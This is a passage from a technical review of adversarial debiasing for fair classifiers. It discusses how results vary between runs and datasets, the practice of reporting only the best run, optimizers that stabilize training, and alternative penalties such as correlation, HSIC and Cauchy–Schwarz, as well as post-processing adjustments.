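In percentage points, the spread on Adult may still be small. If the model predicted a high income for 10% of men, a ratio of 1.19 would mean a gap of only 1.9 points. The paper doesn't report the underlying rates, but unless they were very high, these models were much steadier than the December 2025 ones.

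The German result is less impressive. The dataset has 700 good credit risks among 1,000 applicants, so approving everyone is 70% accurate and gives a selection ratio of 1. The debiased model's accuracy of 69.8% and its tiny spread suggest that it approved almost everyone. Any model that rejected a substantial share of applicants would show a larger spread, because each test set has only about 200 people. Even the untreated model was barely better than approving everyone.

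On the Adult dataset, the debiased model was only about 2 points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The model without debiasing reached 80.4%, well below the usual 85% or so, and predicted a high income for almost no women. The data preparation probably left this model with less information than the models in other studies had.

These results show that one version of adversarial debiasing can meet a parity target on average when someone tunes its strength for each dataset, but a neural network might not do as well. The update that Eberhard's team describes also has no projection term.

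### Best runs and average runs

Begley's results on Adult include adversarial models with a parity gap of half a point, while the December 2025 study reports an average gap of 16 points. Some of the difference comes from code and tuning, but it also arises because Begley's tables give the best model among many, while the December 2025 table describes a typical run.

An engineer could reach either verdict from the December figures alone. Suppose the engineer trains the model several times, with gaps drawn from a normal distribution with mean 16.3 and standard deviation 7.5, and keeps the run with the smallest absolute gap. The next table shows the median result.

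| Number of runs | Median of the smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 points |
| 5 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 1.3 points |

The best adversarial model from 50 runs would typically match the parity penalty's average of 1.3 points. Researchers could therefore report the adversarial method's results accurately and conclude either that it equals the penalty, if they reported the best run, or that it is useless, if they reported the average.

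Reporting only the best run favors methods whose results vary more. Repeating runs can improve the parity penalty's result by at most 1.3 points, because its gap is already close to zero, but it can improve the adversary's by 16 points. More attempts also give a method more chances at a good result, so comparing best runs is fair only if every method gets the same number of attempts.

Adversarial debiasing doesn't always compare well with other methods, even when each method is judged by its best run. When Ganesh and colleagues compared each method's best models on Adult after tuning, the three methods they singled out didn't use an adversary. A search over more than three adversary strengths might have found better adversarial models.

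Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect to reporting the best ones. When the 2018 method predicted all zeros on a dataset, Celis and Keswani left that dataset out of the method's curve. In another experiment, on the share of positive predictions that are wrong, they dropped the correlation levels at which the 2018 method or another rival gave errors or all zeros. They disclose these omissions in the captions, but the curves show the method only where it worked.

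An average can also mislead, because it may not match any actual model. If half of the runs had a gap of 9 points and the other half had a gap of 24, the average would be 16.5, which is far from the gap in any run. Showing the full distribution of gaps and accuracies would avoid both problems, and Begley's plots come closest to doing this.

### Differences between datasets

*Bias Begins with Data* has the broadest evidence on how results vary across datasets. Its collection, FairGround, contains 44 datasets, which give 136 tasks when combined with their protected attributes. The study trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each task with five seeds, or 5,440 models in total. Of these, 680 used adversarial debiasing, which the paper credits to Zhang and colleagues.

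That total allows only one setting per method. The generally good but changeable rank of adversarial debiasing therefore shows how well it performs on a new dataset without retuning. This is a hard test for a method whose best strength varies so much between datasets.

Ranks don't measure the size of an improvement. Many of the interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01 compared with the logistic regression. When changes are this small, a method can rank first by a trivial margin or last without doing any harm.

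The differences between datasets seem to come partly from the datasets themselves. For each method, the study trained another model to predict the method's results from properties of the dataset, such as its mix of column types. These models explained a substantial part of the variation, which they couldn't have done if it came only from random seeds. A researcher therefore can't expect to remove the differences by running more seeds on Adult.

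The favourable studies also show that the accuracy lost in reaching parity depends on the data. In the experiments by Eberhard and colleagues, reaching a selection ratio near 1 reduced accuracy by 2.3 points on Adult and 0.4 on COMPAS. The team used the same predictor and adversary designs for both datasets but tuned the settings separately for each.

### What the spread means for a single deployed model

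A lender or employer usually deploys one model, so its applicants experience the results of a single run rather than the average over ten. With the December 2025 distribution, a single adversarial model would have about an even chance of a wider parity gap than the average untreated model, and only about a one in sixteen chance of a gap below 5 points. With the parity penalty, almost any single run would be acceptable.

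An organization that can train many models can deal with this variation by testing each one on validation data and keeping the fairest one that is accurate enough. The extra computation is modest on tabular data. Ganesh and colleagues measured 1 minute 40 seconds for an adversarial run on Adult, the same as for the untreated model, so 50 runs would take less than an hour and a half. For a large model that takes weeks to train, they suggest choosing a method with consistent scores instead.

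Selecting among runs works only if they differ by more than the error in measuring them, as they do on Adult. The untreated model's gap varied by 0.9 points across splits, compared with 7.5 for the adversarially trained model. If the untreated model's variation is taken as measurement noise, that noise accounts for less than 2% of the adversarially trained model's variance. A model with a small gap on validation data would therefore very probably have a small gap on new people too.

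On a test set like Begley's for COMPAS, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true gaps also varied by 3 points between runs, half the variance in the measured gaps would be noise, and a model that looked 6 points better than average would really be about 3 points better. To estimate the gap without bias, the organization then needs test data from people it didn't use to choose the model.

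The organization also has to repeat the selection whenever it retrains the model. Results vary widely between runs, so the same code and settings that gave a good result last year may produce a much larger gap on this year's data.

A lender that always chooses the run with the smallest gap may still approve different people each time it retrains. Ganesh and colleagues counted a person's prediction as changed if any two models in the set disagreed on it, so two particular models would disagree about fewer people. On COMPAS, the share of changed predictions was already 93% without debiasing. But on Adult it was nearly three times as high with the adversary as without it, so a lender that retrains with an adversary is more likely to reverse decisions about applicants whose circumstances haven't changed.

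## Ways to stabilize the method, and methods that do without an adversary

Adversarial debiasing runs fail for different reasons, so no single change can fix them all. Training the adversary more helps when it lags behind the predictor, but it doesn't allow larger steps, and a better optimizer doesn't stop the predictor from collapsing. Some researchers have therefore dropped the adversary and penalized the difference between groups directly.

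### Keeping the adversary up to date

The obvious remedy for a lagging adversary is to update it several times for each update of the predictor. The table shows what this can achieve in the earlier two-number model, with a = b = 1 and a strength of 9. The adversary is updated first in each round. The middle column assumes a learning rate of 0.1 for both the predictor and the adversary.

| Adversary steps per predictor step | Predictor steps to cut the deviation tenfold | Learning rate must stay below |
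|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.23 |

With five adversary steps per predictor step, the run settles in about a third as many predictor steps. But the highest stable learning rate falls, because a better-fitted adversary responds more strongly to each change in the predictor. Extra adversary steps therefore keep the adversary from lagging behind the predictor, but they don't prevent divergence.

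Extra adversary steps also help with the false resting point described earlier, where training settled with the bias reversed and the adversary at its worst weight. In the model, that point no longer attracts training once the adversary takes five or more small steps per predictor step.

Begley and colleagues tried one and five adversary steps on Adult and COMPAS. They pooled the results with those for other settings, so their plots don't show whether the extra steps helped.

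An engineer can also train both models separately first, so that adversarial training starts with an accurate predictor and an adversary that can already predict the group. This doesn't change whether training is stable, and it can make the first swing worse. With simultaneous updates at a learning rate of 0.1, an untrained adversary drives w from 0.2 to about −0.09 before w recovers. A pretrained adversary drives it to −0.40, because it pushes at full strength from the first step. Raising α gradually from zero would soften that push.

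Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague train in stages and begin each stage with a form of pretraining, in which they freeze the classifier and fit the adversary to its outputs. Their printed algorithm then updates only the classifier until the next stage, so the adversary lags behind again. In the two-number model, a predictor trained against a frozen adversary reaches parity only if the strength α equals ab, and any higher value reverses the bias. They don't test the pretraining separately.

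### Keeping a good model from an unsteady run

If training keeps oscillating, the last model may be much worse than one from a few steps earlier. Celis and Keswani's checkpoint rule deals with this by returning the most accurate model whose statistical rate is above a chosen threshold, but it doesn't make training steadier.

With a minimum rate of 0.9, they compared their method with AIF360's version of the 2018 method and with two methods that use no adversary. They report that on Adult and its synthetic variants, their method was as fair as the other three or fairer, with a small loss of accuracy. The comparison tests their whole method, including the projection and the penalty on average scores, so it doesn't show how much the checkpoint rule contributed.

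Celis and Keswani say that raising the threshold can always make the classifier fairer, because training reached perfect parity at some point on every synthetic dataset. This was possible partly because they give the classifier an extra input, either a random number or a constant. The classifier put more weight on this input when income depended more strongly on sex. With a random number, the decisions become partly random, and decisions made entirely at random satisfy demographic parity without using any information about the applicants.

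The rule can only choose among models that the run produces, so it returns a collapsed model if only collapsed models meet the threshold. Begley and colleagues used code that kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss from the second half of training, but their search still found only collapsed models at the strictest equalized-odds limits.

### Correcting a frozen classifier

To prevent collapse, Begley and colleagues train an ordinary classifier f for accuracy, freeze it, and then train a second network, δ, to correct its scores:

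corrected score = σ(logit f(x) + δ(f(x), x, z))

Only δ is trained against the adversary, with the 2018 update. If δ is zero, the result is the original classifier. The table shows the most accurate model within each limit on the equalized-odds gap.

| Largest gap allowed | Adult: 2018 method | Adult: correction | COMPAS: 2018 method | COMPAS: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 84.3% | 84.2% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
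| 1 point | 75.4% | 83.5% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 points | 75.4% | none found | 53.1% | 72.4% |

The correction produced useful models at two limits where the 2018 method produced only collapsed ones. Under demographic parity, where the 2018 method didn't collapse, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points on Adult. The correction was up to 1.4 points less accurate on COMPAS, though that test set is small.

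One explanation for the improvement is that collapse to a constant output has become harder to reach. Setting every weight to zero in an ordinary network gives a constant output, which is one of the points where the 2018 update can stop, whereas setting every weight in δ to zero gives back the original classifier. Begley and colleagues offer a less specific explanation, that the corrected model stays anchored near an accurate one, but nothing in the formula limits the size of δ, so it could cancel f completely and give everyone the same score.

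They also tested one-network adversarial fairness, which Adel and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reduce the same instability. That method adds a hidden layer to an existing classifier and trains both the label predictor and the adversary on top of that layer. The next table shows what share of all results with a parity gap below 10 points had a gap below 1 point.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
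| 2018 method | 15% | 26% |
| Correction | 12% | 15% |
| One-network method | 4% | 6% |

The best models from all three methods were about equally accurate, but the correction generally had a higher average accuracy and a narrower spread, so a poor choice of settings reduced accuracy less. The 2018 method reached very small gaps most often, but its count includes any collapsed models. The one-network method rarely reached them. The pooled plots don't show whether repeated runs at one setting gave similar gaps.

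Keeping the correction separate lets engineers attach a small network to a large model, or to one they can query but not retrain. It also let Begley and colleagues inspect how the correction worked, using Shapley values, which divide the parity gap among the input features. In the corrected Adult model, marital status and other features still contributed to the gap, but sex and relationship status offset their contributions almost exactly. The debiased model in the 2018 synthetic example used group membership in the same way.

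### Optimizers that damp the rotation

The extragradient method reduces oscillation by looking ahead. Let z hold the weights of both models, and let F(z) hold the gradient that each model is trying to descend. The optimizer takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and applies them from the original position:

z′ = z − ηF(z)

z ← z − ηF(z′)

Each model's update then depends on where the other's parameters are heading as well as on their current values. Judging by the two-number model, this could help a great deal (again with a = b = 1, using the plain penalty and simultaneous updates).

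| Strength α | Learning-rate limit, ordinary | Learning-rate limit, extragradient | Steps to cut the deviation tenfold, ordinary | Steps, extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 44 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 458 | 8 |

Each extragradient step computes the gradients twice. Counting these computations, training at α = 9 takes 44 to settle without extragradient and 6 with it. Training settles at the same point either way, so extragradient doesn't reduce the remaining gap.

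*Quasi-Newton Methods for Saddle Point Problems and Beyond* (Liu and Luo, 2021) uses adversarial debiasing to test an optimizer designed to be even faster. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to step toward a point where all the gradients are zero. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature with less computation, but the standard ones assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. In a min-max problem, the objective should curve upward in the predictor's weights and downward in the adversary's. Liu and Luo therefore estimate the square of the curvature matrix, because the square has no negative eigenvalues.

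They tested the method by training a logistic predictor against an adversary with one weight, at a strength of 0.5, on Adult, a law school dataset and a bank marketing dataset. Each run started with extragradient to get close enough to a solution for the new method to work. The plots compare how fast the gradients shrink under the new method and under extragradient alone, but don't show how accurate or fair the resulting classifiers were.

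A gradient near zero shows only that training has settled, and some of the gap can remain. By the earlier calculation, a strength of 0.5 would leave about two thirds of it if the predictor explains half the variance in the labels. The method is also impractical for large networks, because the curvature matrix has one row and one column per weight. The bank model had about 3,900 weights, so its matrix had about 15 million entries, and a network with a million weights would need a trillion.

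Optimistic methods get a similar look-ahead from only one gradient computation per step, by using the change since the previous gradient as a forecast:

z ← z − 2ηF(z) + ηF(previous z)

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague tried an optimistic version of Adam on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. The table shows their baseline, a standard adversarial setup with ordinary neural networks. The gaps compare low-income applicants and first-generation college applicants with everyone else.

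| Applications | Optimizer | Accuracy | AUC | Low-income gap | First-generation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,442 | Adam | 72.6% | 72.5% | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 4,442 | Optimistic Adam | 74.1% | 74.1% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 26,243 | Adam | 74.9% | 71.8% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 26,243 | Optimistic Adam | 78.6% | 63.1% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

Accuracy rose on both datasets, but AUC fell by almost nine points on the larger one, and one gap narrowed while the other widened. The paper gives only one figure for each setting, so it doesn't show whether the optimistic version made repeated runs more alike, which is the main reason to use it.

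*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) makes the unusual proposal to step backward some of the time. It starts from the game in which one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is (0, 0). From (1, 0), two ordinary steps of size 0.5 lead to (1, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 1), which is farther from the solution than the starting point. In the new scheme, one player steps forward while the other steps backward, and then they swap. With the same step size, this leads from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). In general, each pair of steps of size h multiplies the distance to the solution by 1 − h².

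They prove that a schedule can converge on this game only if it includes negative steps, varies over time, and treats the two players differently. A modified schedule works on general convex-concave problems, but there the guarantee covers only the best point the run visits, not the last one.

Negative steps remain a theoretical idea for debiasing. Neural networks usually violate the convexity assumptions, and random batches could cause trouble even for simple models. In the xy game, both the progress from a pair of steps and the variance added by fresh batch noise are proportional to h², so smaller steps wouldn't reduce the noise that remains.

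### Adapting the strength during training

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague's adaptive rule corrects a badly chosen strength λ by raising it when the ratio of acceptance rates falls below a target. They combined the rule with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose connections are smooth curves learned from the data instead of single weights. They argue that this smoothness stabilizes training by keeping the gradients from changing abruptly. But smooth losses can still produce rotation. The losses in the two-number model are as smooth as possible, and training still diverges if the learning rate is too high.

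The paper's results table shows a trade-off between accuracy and parity, although the paper says the new method consistently outperformed the baselines. With Adam, the new method was more accurate than the standard adversarial baseline (74.9% against 72.6% on the smaller dataset, and 82.4% against 74.9% on the larger), but its parity gaps were wider, at 2.8 to 4.3 points compared with 0.4 to 1.1.

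Some entries in the table also contradict each other. For one model, the table lists the lower acceptance rate as 99.25% of the higher one, which would allow a gap of at most 0.75 percentage points, but it also lists a gap of 2.6 points.

The experiments never use the adaptive rule without the new network, so the rule's own effect is unknown. The training loss still had pronounced spikes, which the paper attributes to the network design. The rule may also add some instability, because it adjusts λ in response to a ratio that fluctuates.

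### A covariance penalty beside the adversary

A direct penalty can support the adversary without replacing it. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, use this approach to assign people to treatments, such as one of several drugs, based on their characteristics. Their training objective is

min over the predictor, max over the adversary: L_P + αL_cov − βL_A

where L_P is low when the chosen treatments have good outcomes. The adversary reads the last hidden layer. L_cov is the average squared covariance between the protected attribute and each of the network's outputs. With two groups of relative size p and 1 − p, each covariance is

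Cov = p(1 − p) × (difference between the groups' average outputs)

Chen and colleagues added the penalty as a safeguard for when adversarial training is unstable, and the two-number model shows why it could work. If the penalty adds ½cw² to the predictor's loss and α = 9, setting c = 4 raises the limit on the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.43. The time to cut the deviation tenfold falls from 44 steps to 5, and the remaining gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.014. Unlike an adversary, the penalty responds to the current predictor without delay.

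They tested the method on data about heart catheterization, email marketing and stroke treatment. They measure unfairness as half the sum of the differences between the two groups' rates for each treatment, which equals the parity gap when there are two treatments. The comparison method, FairPol, first trains a fair representation adversarially and then learns treatments from it. The table shows standard deviations between runs, calculated from the published standard errors over ten runs.

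| Dataset | Treatments | FairPol (points) | FairITR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart catheterization | 2 | 2.6 ± 3.8 | 1.2 ± 0.9 |
| Email marketing | 3 | 3.1 ± 5.1 | 4.8 ± 3.5 |
| Stroke treatment | 4 | 5.8 ± 4.4 | 3.7 ± 1.6 |

FairITR varied less between runs on all three datasets, though the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Chen and colleagues also removed each component in turn on the email and stroke data. The adversary and the penalty each reduced unfairness on their own. Combining them reduced it most and lowered the average treatment outcome by less than 1%.

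On the email data, unfairness fell steadily as the penalty weight rose, reaching about 2 points at a weight of 10, but treatment outcomes declined noticeably above a weight of 2. Unfairness was lowest with an adversary weight of 0.05, and stronger adversaries generally made it worse, so the adversary still needs tuning even with the safeguard.

### Google's correlation penalty

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. The system acts against the item if its score is high enough, so a false positive hurts the user behind it. The original linear model's false positive rate for one group of users was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else.

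Some of that difference arose because the group had more borderline items, on which human raters were uncertain. The team therefore also compared items with similar ratings, which seems to be the basis of these ratios:

| Model | False positive rate relative to everyone else |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Network with an adversary | 1.04 |
| Network with a correlation penalty | 1.05 |

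The largest improvement came from switching to a better model with no fairness term at all. The adversary, which read the last hidden layer, then removed most of the remaining difference. But Beutel and colleagues found adversarial training "sometimes unstable" and hard to do reliably, so they developed a penalty that worked about as well and was easier to train:

L_P + λ |Corr(Ŷ, Z)|

They compute the correlation only on items that follow the policy, because they aim to equalize false positive rates. (The printed formula for the correlation multiplies two sums that are both always zero. It should sum the products.) The ratios are averages over ten training runs, but the paper gives no figures for how much more stable the penalty was.

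For two groups, the correlation is

Corr = √(p(1 − p)) × (difference in average scores) / (standard deviation of scores)

Dividing by the standard deviation prevents the predictor from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its scores toward a constant. If it moves everyone's score halfway toward the average, the difference between groups and the covariance both halve, but the correlation stays the same. The predictor can still lower the correlation by spreading scores more widely within each group, even if the difference in averages remains.

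The penalty also misses any difference that leaves the groups' average scores equal, as in the earlier example where everyone in group 0 scored 0.5 and group 1 was split between 0.2 and 0.8.

Adding a second correlation term for another group of users lowered that group's false positive ratio to 1.11. The group's own false positive rate didn't fall, so the ratio must have improved because the system produced more false positives for everyone else. Adversarial training could produce the same result, since it also rewards equality regardless of who gains or loses.

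### Gap penalties and comparisons of whole distributions

The gap penalty, or direct parity penalty, is simpler than the correlation penalty:

L_P + λ |mean(Ŷ in group 0) − mean(Ŷ in group 1)|

For equality of opportunity, the averages include only people with the favourable label. The penalty has the same blind spot as correlation.

Another option is to penalize mutual information, the optimal adversary's advantage over chance:

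Σ P(ŷ, z) ln [P(ŷ, z) / (P(ŷ) P(z))]

The penalty therefore directly computes what the adversary has to learn. For a yes/no prediction and a few groups, this takes only a table of frequencies. But to get a gradient, the program has to estimate those frequencies from average scores, and the penalty then misses the same differences as the gap penalty.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares people in pairs:

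HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K is a table of how similar the predictions are for each pair of people, L is a table of how similar their protected attributes are, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when people with similar attributes tend to get similar predictions. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a bell curve, and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the predictions and the attribute are independent, so it can detect dependence of any shape. The program computes it on small batches, where weak dependence is hard to distinguish from chance.

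The penalty from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* uses the two groups' score distributions, p and q:

D = −ln [(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)]

D is zero only if the distributions are identical. The program estimates it from the average similarity of scores within each group and between the groups, measuring similarity with a bell curve of a chosen width. The width determines which differences the penalty can detect. In the example where one group scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.2 and 0.8, the gap and correlation penalties are both zero. D is about 8.3 with a width of 0.1 but only 0.004 with a width of 1, because the wider curve treats all these scores as nearly the same.

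*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* also argues from theory that D gives tighter control of unfairness than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, because D is never the larger of the two for bell-shaped distributions. That inequality supports the opposite conclusion, since it means that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees a small D, but not the reverse.

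The experimental results are more convincing. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, all three penalties nearly closed a parity gap of 16.5 points:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equality-of-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

Only the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also reduced the equality-of-opportunity gap, which was 8.4 points without debiasing. This is surprising because the penalty does not use the true labels. Men and women have very different rates of high income in these data, so a useful classifier can keep both gaps small only by giving women a higher false positive rate than men, which would still violate equalized odds.

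Methods without an adversary can also be unstable. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, accuracy under the gap penalty had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across ten splits, compared with 1.1 for the untreated model. A stronger penalty doesn't always improve fairness either. In one sweep on Adult, raising the weight of the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, but fairness got worse at 0.1.

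### Adjusting scores after training

Post-processing avoids joint training. Hardt and colleagues use a separate cut-off for each group, and an engineer can reach demographic parity by choosing the cut-offs so that each group has the same approval rate.

The method based on work by Feldman and colleagues changes the scores instead:

new score = G⁻¹(F_z(old score))

F_z converts a person's score to a rank within their own group, and G⁻¹ converts that rank to a score on a scale shared by both groups. People at the 80th percentile of either group therefore get the same new score.

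In the 2018 synthetic example, this adjustment leads to the same decisions as adversarial debiasing. The ordinary model was σ(0.7u + 0.7r), with an average logit of 0 in group 0 and 1.4 in group 1. Moving both averages to the midpoint gives σ(0.7(u − r) + 0.7), while adversarial training gave σ(0.6(u − r) + 0.6). Both models approve a person exactly when u − r is greater than −1, but the adjustment needs only the two group averages.

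In Begley and colleagues' tests, score adjustment and adversarial training also performed equally well on the Adult dataset. But both kinds of adjustment require each person's group membership when the system is in use, and Beutel and colleagues had this information for only a small number of users.

Adjustment also can't improve how well a model ranks people within a group. If the model predicts one group's outcomes better than another's, equalizing the error rates may require making some decisions about the better-predicted group partly at random.

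### Where an adversary might still have an advantage

With two groups and a single output score, simpler methods can directly measure what an adversary estimates. An adversary should be more useful when the protected attribute has many values or is continuous.

If an attribute has 20 equally common values, a batch of 128 people contains about six from each group. At an approval rate of 50%, each group's measured rate has a standard error of about 20 points, so a gap penalty computed on that batch is mostly noise. The adversary's weights, by contrast, retain information from earlier batches.

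The closest test of this argument doesn't support it. Defrance and colleagues compared methods with one limit for sex, age and race, and LAFTR did worse than penalties without an adversary. But LAFTR's adversary takes a hidden layer as input, so an adversary that takes only the output might have done better.

For continuous attributes, an adversary's advantage depends on what it predicts. Suppose applicants are aged 20, 40 or 60 in equal numbers, and the model gives them scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The correlation between age and score is zero, even though the 40-year-olds score much lower. An adversary trained to minimize squared error also misses this difference, because the average age is 40 at both scores. An adversary that predicts an age bracket would detect it, since everyone with a score of 0.4 is 40. HSIC would also detect it, and it requires no adversary.

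Direct comparisons are still missing. Celis and Keswani leave continuous and many-valued attributes to future work, and Chen and colleagues use two groups throughout. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* describes how to extend its penalty to several attributes, but its main results are for sex and race separately, with two groups each.
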